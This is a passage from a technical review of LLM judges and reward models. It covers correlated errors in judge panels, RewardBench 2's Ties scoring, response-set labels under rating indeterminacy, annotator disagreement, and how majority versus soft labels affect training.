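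Ties count against a judge when one response really is better. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one response is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive, the two-order rule alone lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0%. A developer therefore needs to know both the judge and the kind of pair before choosing a correction.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, found that certain patterns in a judge's hidden state, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt, accompany biased scores. When they added such a pattern, the judge gave biased scores to unaltered answers, and subtracting it restored the original scores on altered ones. These consistent effects suggest that the errors are systematic rather than random.

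### The effective number of judges

Real judges' errors are usually somewhere between independent and identical. To measure how closely two judges' errors are related, we can record a 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right, then calculate the correlation ρ between the two records. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items.

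Suppose there are *n* judges, each record has variance σ², and every two judges have the same correlation ρ. The variance of the average record is then

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

With *m* independent judges it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same household or town tend to give similar answers. For nine judges with ρ = 0.5, the effective number of judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. Adding more judges of the same kind helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.

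If a panel of nine judges has a low effective number, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would be. The panel may still be accurate, because the judges could make few errors but make them on the same items.

### How much error models share

Kohli applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the four tests use questions that 100 people each answered, with the most common answer as the gold label. In two of these, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. The fourth test, RewardBench, consists of ordinary preference pairs.

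| Test | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the best single judge | Accuracy of the panel | Predicted accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The nine judges' votes were therefore equivalent to about two independent votes. On MNLI, all nine gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

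Hard questions could produce this result without any shared bias, since every judge is more likely to fail on them. Kohli allowed for this by grouping the questions by how much people disagreed and simulating independent judges within each group. On MNLI, difficulty measured this way accounted for only 7% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy, or 13.5% with finer groups. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty for a model, since people might find a question easy because they all know a fact that none of the models learned.

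On ambiguous questions, a judge that gives a reasonable minority answer counts as wrong. When Kohli kept only the questions on which at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number rose from 2.18 to 2.67. Ambiguity may therefore explain part of the shared error, but most of it remained.

Choosing models from different companies made little difference. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, 0.60. A smaller panel with only the best judge from each family had an effective number of 1.93, lower than the full panel's. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered the effective number, to 1.94.

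Better ways of counting the votes did not help much either. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and estimating each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of votes. The reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap. A counting rule can do little when the judges make the same mistake, because none of the votes are for the right answer.

A second panel study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), found somewhat less overlap. Its ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges in the main test, 3.36 on UltraFeedback and 2.89 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The main test result implies an average correlation of about 0.2, compared with 0.44 among Kohli's judges on RewardBench. The two studies used different judges, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

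Even this smaller overlap affects leaderboards. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs, treating their 1,000 votes as independent makes the result look too certain. With an effective number of 3.51 judges, the margin of error should be about 1.7 times as wide. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows that treating each pair, rather than each vote, as one observation can change a test's conclusion.

Models also make the same errors on tasks other than judging. Kohli cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, in which Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that chose at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

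### Why panels can still be worth using

The best-known case for panels is *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga and colleagues, 2024). According to Kohli, the paper found that panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. That seems to conflict with the finding that the best single judge does at least as well as a panel. Kohli's explanation is that the paper compared panels with the average judge, and a panel can beat its average member without beating its best.

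In Kohli's data, too, the panel beat its average member. It scored 72.0% on MNLI, 4.5 points above the nine judges' average of 67.5%. The best judge matched the panel, but Kohli could identify it only by checking every judge against the gold labels. A developer without such labels may reasonably use a panel rather than risk choosing a weak judge.

The panel can be small, since five of Kohli's nine judges supplied 90% of the full panel's effective votes. Extra judges can even lower accuracy: removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points. Developers who have some gold labels should therefore use them to choose the judges.

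### When every judge lacks the same information

None of these gains solves the problem of missing knowledge. Suppose nine judges compare the two answers about the last train from Leeds to York, and none has the timetable. The wrong answer is more detailed and sounds more confident, so each judge picks it 80% of the time and is right 20% of the time. If the nine vote independently, their majority is right only 2% of the time, because Condorcet's theorem works in reverse when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

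The judges in this example all rely on the same misleading cue, though they don't copy one another. Over many train questions, their errors would be correlated, because most of them would accept a confident answer whether it was right or wrong.

Giving the timetable to one judge barely helps. Even if that judge is always right, the other eight usually outvote it, and the majority is right only about 6% of the time. Most of the judges need the timetable, or the voting rule has to give more weight to a judge with evidence.

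Missing context can produce the same false confidence. If all nine judges assume that a user asking about tipping is in the United States, they will all prefer the response that recommends 20%. That response could be right about American customs and still be bad advice for a diner in Tokyo. The judges' agreement reflects a shared assumption about the user, so another judge with the same assumption would add no information.

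None of the kitten names is wrong, so models that choose the same one aren't making the same error. If every model chose Pebble, that would show only that they have similar preferences.

Disagreement within a panel is more informative. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous and 63.1% when at least one judge dissented, so a developer could use split votes to choose pairs for human review. But the panel's disagreement correlated only weakly with disagreement among people (0.30), so this check would miss many pairs on which people differ.

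## RewardBench 2: questions with several correct answers

Kohli's panel had to choose one answer to every question, as most tests of judges require. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six groups, and only five of the groups require a single choice. Those five cover factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic. Each of their prompts comes with one good response and three bad ones, and a model passes if it scores the good one highest. The sixth group, Ties, has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow."

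About 70% of the benchmark's prompts come from people's real conversations with chatbots. Malik and colleagues wrote the Ties questions themselves with help from AI models. They produced the answers by varying a model's instructions, then checked them by hand.

As with the kitten question, nothing in the rainbow question makes one correct answer, such as red, better than another, such as green. But the rainbow question also has plainly wrong answers, such as brown. A model that gave every answer the same score would treat the correct answers equally but fail to distinguish them from the wrong ones. The Ties group therefore tests whether a model gives the correct answers similar scores and ranks all of them above the wrong ones.

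### The scoring rule

A reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so the test can't demand equality. It compares two gaps instead. The spread is the difference between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers. The margin is the difference between the lowest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored wrong one. The rule has two parts:

- **Accuracy:** every correct answer scores above every wrong one, so the margin is greater than zero.
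- **Margin test:** the margin is greater than the spread.

The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two, although the paper doesn't state the weights. Two invented cases show the difference.

| Scores of correct answers | Best wrong answer | Spread | Margin | Accurate | Passes the margin test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, 4.6, 4.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 5.0, 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | Yes | No |

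The logistic function, which Skywork's team used to find errors, converts these gaps into the model's probability that one answer is better than another. With the scores in the top row, the highest-scoring correct answer has at most a 62% chance of beating another correct answer, and every correct answer has at least an 82% chance of beating a wrong one. With the scores in the bottom row, one correct answer has an 86% chance of beating the other, but the other has only a 55% chance of beating a wrong answer.

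In reinforcement learning with the bottom-row scores, a chat model would gain 0.2 points by moving from the wrong answer to the less favoured correct one, and another 1.8 by then moving to the favourite. Training would therefore push it harder towards one particular correct answer than towards being correct. Malik and colleagues designed the margin test so that the signal for correctness would outweigh the signal that reduces variety among correct answers.

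The rule works on any scoring scale because it compares gaps within one model, and doubling every score doubles both the spread and the margin. The rule is also strict, because it depends on the most extreme scores. Suppose a model gives six rainbow colours 5.0, indigo (which many people leave out) 3.9, and the best wrong answer 3.0. The spread is then 1.1 and the margin 0.9, so the question fails the margin test because of indigo alone.

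Malik and colleagues also tested LLM judges by having them rate each answer separately from one to ten and treating the ratings as reward scores. The judges often gave several answers the same rating. In the five groups other than Ties, a judge loses credit when a bad response shares the top rating with the good one. In Ties, equal ratings can help, since a judge that gives every rainbow colour a ten and brown a one has no spread among its ratings of the correct answers.

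### How far the models differed

Malik and colleagues listed 21 of the strongest models they tested in 2025. Their Ties scores ranged from 67.2 to 90.6.

| Model | Type | Ties score | Average of all six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, based on Llama 3.1 70B | LLM judge | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 81.2 | 84.1 |
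| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Qwen3 8B | Reward model | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Qwen3 4B | Reward model | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 67.2 | 75.4 |

With 102 questions, a score near 80 has a margin of error of about eight points. The difference between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between LMUnit and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is too large for that.

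The best model overall, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was only tenth on Ties. It still scored higher there than its predecessor of the same size and model family, which scored 74.1. The average on the other five groups rose more, from 72.9 to 84.7. Better preference pairs apparently helped with Ties even though Liu and colleagues had discarded the pairs their annotators could not decide. But the Ties score combines accuracy with the margin test, so the new model may only have become better at recognising wrong answers.

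Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, which gives a more controlled comparison. They used the same combined preference data with nine different starting models and reported the best result for each. The Ties scores ranged from 54.1 to 88.3, a difference of 34 points. No other group's scores varied by more than 14 points. Even with one starting model and one dataset, the Ties score ranged from 31.1 to 58.2 depending on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

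So two reward models can learn from identical labels and still treat equally good answers very differently. This fits Skywork's observation that models differ in their biases, but the Ties score measures only how strongly a model prefers some correct answers, not which ones. Two models that score 67 might both favour red, and a panel of them would keep that bias, or one might favour red and the other green.

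It is also unclear how much a poor Ties score harms a finished chat model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 draft answers on seven standard tests. The overall RewardBench 2 score correlated strongly with the results, at 0.87, while the Ties score correlated less. This is expected, because the pick depends only on which draft scores highest, so a large spread in scores among the correct drafts does no harm.

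In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps does matter. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train chat models, but they measured average performance on nine tests, not the variety of the answers. Their argument for the margin test is plausible, but these experiments provide no evidence for or against it.

### Why newer studies leave Ties out

Several studies from 2026 use RewardBench 2 without this group. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits it because it doesn't suit the paper's evaluation setting. *EnGRICH* (2026) also drops the 102 questions. It turns the other 1,763 into 5,289 comparisons, each between the good response and one of the bad ones, a format that can't include a second good response.

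*VERA* (2026) keeps the Ties questions but has its judges select a response instead of scoring every one. Selecting one colour can show that a judge recognises a correct answer, but not that it finds two answers equally good, so *VERA* notes that its Ties results are not comparable with the published scores. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still describes the full benchmark, with Ties among its six categories.

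Leaving out the Ties group can change how models compare. LMUnit's average is 5.1 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's with Ties and 1.5 points above without it. A developer who saw only the averages without Ties would consider the two judges nearly equal, although LMUnit is much better at handling questions with several correct answers. We can't tell from the 2025 scores how current judges handle such questions, because newer models have replaced most of those in the table.

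### Forced-choice and response-set labels

The people who supply gold labels can also find several answers correct. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) extend their earlier work on toxicity to 11 rating tasks, including rating the relevance, fluency and factual consistency of text. They call it "rating indeterminacy" when a grader could reasonably give more than one rating because the item lacks context or the criterion is vague.

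Their response-set labels let a grader mark a comment as "toxic", "not toxic" or both.

Forced choice loses information that later analysis cannot recover. Suppose 100 people label two comments as toxic or not toxic. For the first comment, 50 are sure it is toxic and 50 are sure it isn't. For the second, all 100 are undecided and pick at random. Each comment gets about 50 votes for each label. Response sets, which record every label a grader finds reasonable, distinguish the two comments, because 50% of the graders accept "toxic" for the first and 100% accept it for the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice labels can recover the response sets only when the options cover every case, for instance with a "maybe" for graders who find both labels reasonable.

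The loss can also change which judge looks best. Imagine 100 comments, of which 40 are clearly toxic, 30 are clearly harmless and 30 could reasonably get either label. When people must choose, they call the last 30 "not toxic". Judge A agrees with people about which labels are reasonable for each comment, but when forced to choose, it calls the unclear comments "toxic". Judge B considers the unclear comments plainly harmless and also misses five of the clearly toxic ones.

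Suppose a website wants to remove every comment that could reasonably count as toxic. According to the people's response sets, it should remove 70.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's forced choices | 70% | 95% |
| Comments the judge would remove | 70 | 35 |
| Removal decisions that match people's response sets | 100% | 65% |

Judge B scores better under forced choice, even though judge A shares people's views. Judge A differs from people only in which label it picks when it finds both reasonable, but under forced choice every such difference counts as an error. Judge B loses no points for considering the unclear comments plainly harmless, because people also call those comments "not toxic" when they must choose.

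Guerdan and colleagues found a similar reversal with real judges on a set of online comments. Mistral Small ranked first of eight judges when their toxicity judgments were compared with response sets, but seventh by forced-choice agreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked first by forced-choice agreement, did 30% worse than Mistral Small at matching people's decisions. In the final version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers nine judges, those chosen by the usual validation performed up to 31% worse.

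The ranking does not always change. On SNLI, one of the sentence-comparison tests that Kohli also used, the judge that ranked first on a common forced-choice measure also gave the most accurate overall rates. But on the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one such measure, and choosing it would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

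These results depend on an assumption about how often a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The datasets contained only forced-choice human labels, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the response sets and varied this rate. To find a realistic range, they asked each LLM judge to rate every item ten times in each format. On fluency, the rate ran from about 10% for one judge to 53% for another. The rate for people may fall anywhere in that range or outside it, so the reversals show what can happen under plausible conditions but not how often it happens in practice.

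Their preferred measure is the average squared difference between how often people accept each label and how often the judge does. It doesn't require relabelling a whole dataset. With only 100 items labelled in both formats, they could estimate the missing response sets well enough to choose judges almost as good as those they chose with complete information. But response sets may take graders more effort, and the method works only with a fixed list of labels, not with continuous scores such as those of a reward model. The Ties rule serves a similar purpose for continuous scores.

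### Adding a tie option

For pairwise comparisons, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a clearly defined tie option. It could also reduce the bias that reaches a reward model. Suppose LLM judges must choose between red and green in many pairs, and they pick red 80% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels exactly will score red higher by

ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39

It would learn the same gap if red really were the better answer 80% of the time. If the judges instead call the pairs ties, a developer can count each tie as half a win for each colour, which makes the best-fitting gap ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. Forced choices would also give a gap near zero if the judges picked at random, so the tie option is most useful when they favour one colour. Malik and colleagues trained their reward models on pairs with one winner each, so their results don't show how much tie labels would help.

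One objection is that a judge could call a tie whenever a comparison is difficult. *SESSE* (2026), for example, describes a method that breaks a judgment into parts and counts the votes for each response, with equal votes producing a tie. On 1,000 pairs from the original RewardBench, all of which have a labelled winner, the method tied on 21.3% with Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, but only 2.6% with Google's Gemini Flash Lite.

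The voting method produced many ties that the small model could have avoided by comparing the two responses as a whole. When it did so, it picked the labelled winner on 66.7% of the tied pairs, almost as often as on the rest (69.8%).

How a developer counts such ties greatly affects the measured accuracy. *SESSE* leaves them out and reports an accuracy of 66.3% with the small model. This would fall to 62.8% if each tie counted as half right, and to 52.2% if each counted as wrong. Leaving ties out is the most generous method, because a judge can raise its accuracy by deciding only the easy pairs.

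Half credit for a tie largely answers the objection for pairs that have a winner. If a judge has a 70% chance of picking the right response, picking a winner earns 0.7 points on average and a tie earns 0.5, so a developer who selects judges by this score will prefer one that picks a winner whenever it has useful evidence. Malik and colleagues apply the same principle to judges that give several responses the top rating. A correct response earns half a point in a two-way tie and a quarter in a four-way tie, the same as the average score from guessing among the tied responses. If a pair's gold label is a tie, the judge should get full credit for a tie and none for picking a winner.

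A tie option causes trouble if judges also use it to say "I don't know." A judge without the timetable might call the two Leeds train times a tie, even though only one is right. A reward model trained on that label would learn to score a wrong time as highly as the correct one. A separate "cannot tell" option would let a developer send the pair to a judge that can look up the timetable. The tipping question needs different treatment because each response is better in one of the two cities. A grader using response sets could mark both "A is better" and "B is better" for that question, but would mark only "tie" for the kitten names.

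Developers can check whether a judge overuses ties by testing it on pairs where both answers are correct and pairs where only one is. The Ties questions supply both kinds. For example, a judge should call red against green a tie, but not red against brown. If it calls both pairs ties, it is failing to separate right answers from wrong ones. A judge that picks a winner in both has a preference between red and green that the question doesn't justify.

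## Diverging Preferences: questions on which annotators disagree

Malik and colleagues wrote their Ties questions to have several correct answers. Such questions aren't marked in everyday preference data, but disagreement among people who label the same pair can reveal them. Public datasets often give each pair one combined label, which hides this disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets, looked for the reasons people disagreed, and tested how reward models and LLM judges handled the same pairs.

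### How often people disagreed, and why

Four people compared each of the roughly 10,000 pairs of responses in MultiPref. They chose one response or a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response separately from one to five. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between a person's scores for the two responses as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

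Diverging Preferences counts a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless nobody had a significant preference. Three votes for A and one strong vote for B would count, but slight preferences in opposite directions would not. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The usual release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, so it understates how much the annotators disagreed.

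Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why annotators disagreed. They sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals, and errors. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58).

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
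|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | Asked whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, one response takes 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Refusals: comply or refuse | Asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one response helps and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
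| Errors | Asked for a way to find a generator of a multiplicative group, one response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding primes | 14% | 24% |

Annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons, so the percentages overlap. The other style categories were formatting (20% and 32%), taste in creative writing (14% and 22%) and technical level (10% in both). Disagreement over two different ways of refusing accounted for 20% in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2.

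Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research had found that annotators favour longer responses on average, but some people prefer shorter ones, like the 53-word answer about the necklace. The underspecified tasks resemble the tipping question, and stating the missing context could settle many of them, but they made up only about a fifth of the sample. Many of the remaining disagreements depend on the reader.

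### What an LLM judge does when people split

Zhang and colleagues gave the pairs to an LLM judge, using the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, and counted how often it chose a winner instead of a tie.

| Human labels | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| People agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most people called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| People diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
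| People diverged strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge called ties more often when people did. But on MultiPref it named a winner as often when people disagreed as when they agreed on one. The result is less clear on HelpSteer2, where the rate for all diverging pairs falls between the rates for pairs people tied and pairs where they agreed on a winner. A likely explanation is that the judge uses a tie to mean that the responses are about equally good, which doesn't fit two very different responses that each have strong supporters.

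Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call these pairs ties, and they conclude that LLM judges promote the majority preference. The table doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it counts how often the judge picked a winner without showing whether the majority picked the same one.

### Which strategies the judge prefers

A lean toward one response would do less harm if the kind of response it favored varied from pair to pair. To see whether it did, Zhang and colleagues took diverging pairs from MultiPref whose prompts came from a set of potentially harmful requests. In some pairs, one response complied and the other refused, while in others both refused but only one had a particular feature, such as advice to seek professional help.

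| Feature that only one response has | Judge preferred it | Judge preferred the other | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the request | 68% | 18% | 13% |
| Refuses and encourages professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Refuses and suggests a solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Refuses and criticises the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Refuses with a clear statement that it cannot comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

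The judge preferred compliance to refusal. Among refusals, it preferred those that offered help to plain ones, and even tended to favour those that scolded the user. Length may explain part of this, since a refusal with advice or criticism is usually longer than "I can't help with that," and the comparison does not control for length. The table also does not show how people voted on the same pairs. If three of the four annotators usually preferred the response that complied, the judge was following the majority.

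Zhang and colleagues compared two other strategies for handling underspecified prompts. A chatbot asked about tipping can ask a clarifying question ("Which city are you in?") or cover several possibilities ("About 20% in New York, nothing in Tokyo"). They collected responses to such prompts from three chat models, classified them with GPT-4o, and had an LLM judge score each one out of ten. Responses that presented several interpretations averaged 8.48, and clarifying questions averaged 6.94.

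The judge sees only one turn of the conversation, so it can't credit a clarifying question for the better answer the user might receive after naming the city. The question looks like an empty response. This criticism may be fair for some requests. Reading about the customs of two cities takes the user less time than another exchange, but listing every interpretation of a vague programming task could take pages.

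These preferences can change a leaderboard. Suppose two chat models are equally good on 80 of 100 prompts, and each wins half of those. On the other 20, people are evenly split over whether to help, and one model always refuses while the other always complies. At the rates in the table, counting a tie as half a win, the refusing model gets about 25% of the wins on those 20 prompts. Its total is about 40 + 5 = 45 wins, against 55 for the other model, although people would have given each model 50. If a developer used the same verdicts as training labels, the refusing model would learn to comply more often, even though nobody had decided that it should.

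Zhang and colleagues found real cases in WildBench, a benchmark that uses LLM judges on requests from real users. They examined the 50 prompts that their detection method ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused, and WildBench's judge preferred compliance every time. Eight of the 50 prompts were underspecified. In six of those eight, a model had asked for clarification, and the judge preferred another response in five. Six cases are very few, but the result is in the same direction as the larger test's.

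*Diverging Preferences* recommends that general benchmarks leave out prompts on which annotators disagree. That would make comparisons fairer, but the benchmarks would no longer measure how a model handles risky or vague requests. Developers could test that separately, with a judge that is given the intended policy.

### Predicting a spread of opinions

Finding divisive pairs normally requires several human labels per pair. Zhang and colleagues instead tried to predict them with a reward model that gives each response a distribution of rewards rather than a single score.

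A single score cannot do this well. A small gap between two scores might mean that everyone found the responses similar, or that half the annotators loved one and half loved the other. The new model predicts a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. It treats the difference between the rewards of A and B as normally distributed, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

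The correlation ρ, which the model uses only in training, accounts for people judging similar responses alike. Fixed thresholds turn the difference into a label. A difference within 0.5 of zero is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Training fits the model's predicted share of each label to the annotators' share as closely as possible.

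If the means are equal, the spread alone determines the prediction:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Significantly A | Slightly A | Tie | Slightly B | Significantly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2.0 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

An ordinary reward model would give A and B equal scores in both rows, although only the annotators in the second row disagree much.

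Zhang and colleagues measured how well each method detects diverging pairs using AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. Random guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary reward models, with a small score gap treated as a sign of disagreement, scored 0.40 to 0.49. The new model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, while picking the preferred response about as often as an ordinary model. A variant that predicts how many annotators would give each score from one to five reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2.

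An AUROC of 0.65 is an improvement, but it means the wrong pair is still ranked first about 35% of the time. That is good enough for choosing which prompts a person should check, as Zhang and colleagues did with WildBench, but too unreliable for deleting training data automatically.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary pairwise choices cannot determine the spread of the rewards. If a model doubles every mean and standard deviation, the probability that A beats B stays the same, so the data fit both versions equally well. The thresholds used by Zhang and colleagues help because the same doubling would change the predicted share of ties. Their comparison model without thresholds detected divergence less well (0.549 and 0.573), though it also differed in other ways.

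Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two rough labels for each response, one for whether it exceeds a low standard of quality and one for whether it exceeds a high standard. In their tests, this improved accuracy and the predicted probabilities. But the rough labels came from another reward model or from LLM judges, so any bias in those models could carry over to the new reward model.

The bell curve is also limiting because it has one peak, while two opposed camps produce two. *Diffusion Reward Models* describes a model that can predict several peaks, and on the HelpSteer2 data it did so more often where people disagreed more. Extreme disagreement is still hard to predict. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), models predicted higher variance for more divided items but underestimated it for the most divided ones.

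### Neutral as a writer, decisive as a judge

Many of the pairs above involve style. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) chose questions with more at stake, such as moral dilemmas, political controversies and unsolved scientific problems, along with some matters of taste. Their benchmark has about 900 questions from ten datasets, and each question has two possible positions. Where they had the distribution of human answers, they generally kept questions on which no answer had more than 70% support.

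They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in three roles. As a writer, the model answered the question and could call it debatable. As a judge, it read two short texts by another copy of the same model, one for each position. It either compared them, with a tie allowed, or scored each from zero to ten. In the debate role, two copies argued over three rounds and a third picked a winner or called a tie. They measured neutrality as the share of "debatable" answers, ties or equal scores.

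The models were generally most neutral when writing. Their neutrality dropped most when they compared two texts directly, and this was true of all five models and across the datasets. A chatbot that tells a user a question is debatable may therefore pick a side when it labels training data. For example, the judges tended to favour "no" on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, although the evidence is mixed.

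A judge may pick a winner because one text is better argued, so its choice does not always reveal an opinion on the question. The judges were instructed to consider helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and Radharapu and colleagues noticed that judges scoring the texts separately often gave equal marks when both were well argued. Their debate test is stronger evidence, because each judge called ties at nearly the same rate after the debaters were replaced with other models. The judge's own habits seemed to matter more than the arguments.

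The available options also affect a model's answers. In an early trial, GPT-4o often chose a side when the prompt did not offer a neutral option, so the researchers added one in every role. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports a more hopeful result on a different task, in which models answered questions about court opinions and could choose "Unknown/Hard to Say". The models were less certain on questions where the three human annotators disagreed more. Perhaps models report doubt more readily with "hard to say" than with "tie", because choosing "tie" means declaring two texts equal.

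Neutrality is not always right, either. Radharapu and colleagues point out that alcohol laws differ between countries, and a developer may want a definite answer for each. They also accept that people can disagree about whether a question is open, as with the historical existence of Adam and Eve.

### Predicting one person's choices

If people disagree because they want different things, a judge could try to predict what one particular person would choose. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators and 4,200 judgments. The annotators compared responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and could choose A, B or neutral. Each judged 100 pairs per task. The researchers kept 60 for testing and drew examples for the judge's prompt from the other 40.

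The judge received one to eight of a person's earlier choices, sometimes with a record of their clicks and sometimes with a transcript of them explaining the choice. It then predicted whether that person would prefer either response in a new pair and, if so, which one.

| Method | Exact matches, harmlessness | Exact matches, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among three options | 33.3% | 33.3% |
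| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without personal examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |

These results are for the recommended set-up, whereas the average gain across all four models and every type of prompt was only 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness. Explanations helped most, but took about five times as long to collect as the click records. The click records tended to make the predictions worse.

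The gain seems to come from using each annotator's own examples. When He and colleagues used examples from other annotators instead, average accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness.

The evidence that the judge learned much about each person is weaker. When an annotator disagreed with the consensus, the judge predicted that annotator's label about 36% of the time. The paper stresses that a method that always predicts the consensus would score zero on these pairs. Choosing at random among three labels, however, would score 33%. Averaged over its configurations, PersonaJudge also did not significantly beat a rule that always predicts a person's most common label, such as "neutral", without using a language model.

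Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often chose "neutral" in one also tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.73). So a human tie label depends partly on who is labelling, which is a problem for using ties as gold labels.

### Is the majority label a fair target?

Using the majority label is defensible. A company that offers one assistant to everybody needs a default, and if 70% of users prefer the short answer about necklaces, making it the default pleases more of them. Taking the majority also keeps an occasional careless vote from deciding the label.

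The objection to majority-vote labels is that they record a 70% vote as 100%. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that the method of combining votes determines which valid interpretations remain available to the trained model. A developer can instead keep the proportion as a "soft" label of 0.7. The reward model then learns a limited gap between the two responses' scores, whereas a label of 1 keeps pushing the scores further apart.

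Soft labels don't resolve the disagreement, because the short answer still scores higher. A chat model trained to maximise that score will still learn to give the short answer, though the training signal is weaker. Keeping the minority's votes matters most if the developer uses them, for example by offering a choice of length or leaving the pair out of a leaderboard.

In experiments by Fang and colleagues, majority labels had no consistent effect on accuracy. With a small Llama model and MultiPref data, they raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 75.9% but lowered it on Chatbot Arena votes from 59.3% to 57.1%. With another dataset, HelpSteer3, they lowered both. Majority labels also tended to make the predicted probabilities less reliable, as one would expect from training on labels that overstate certainty.

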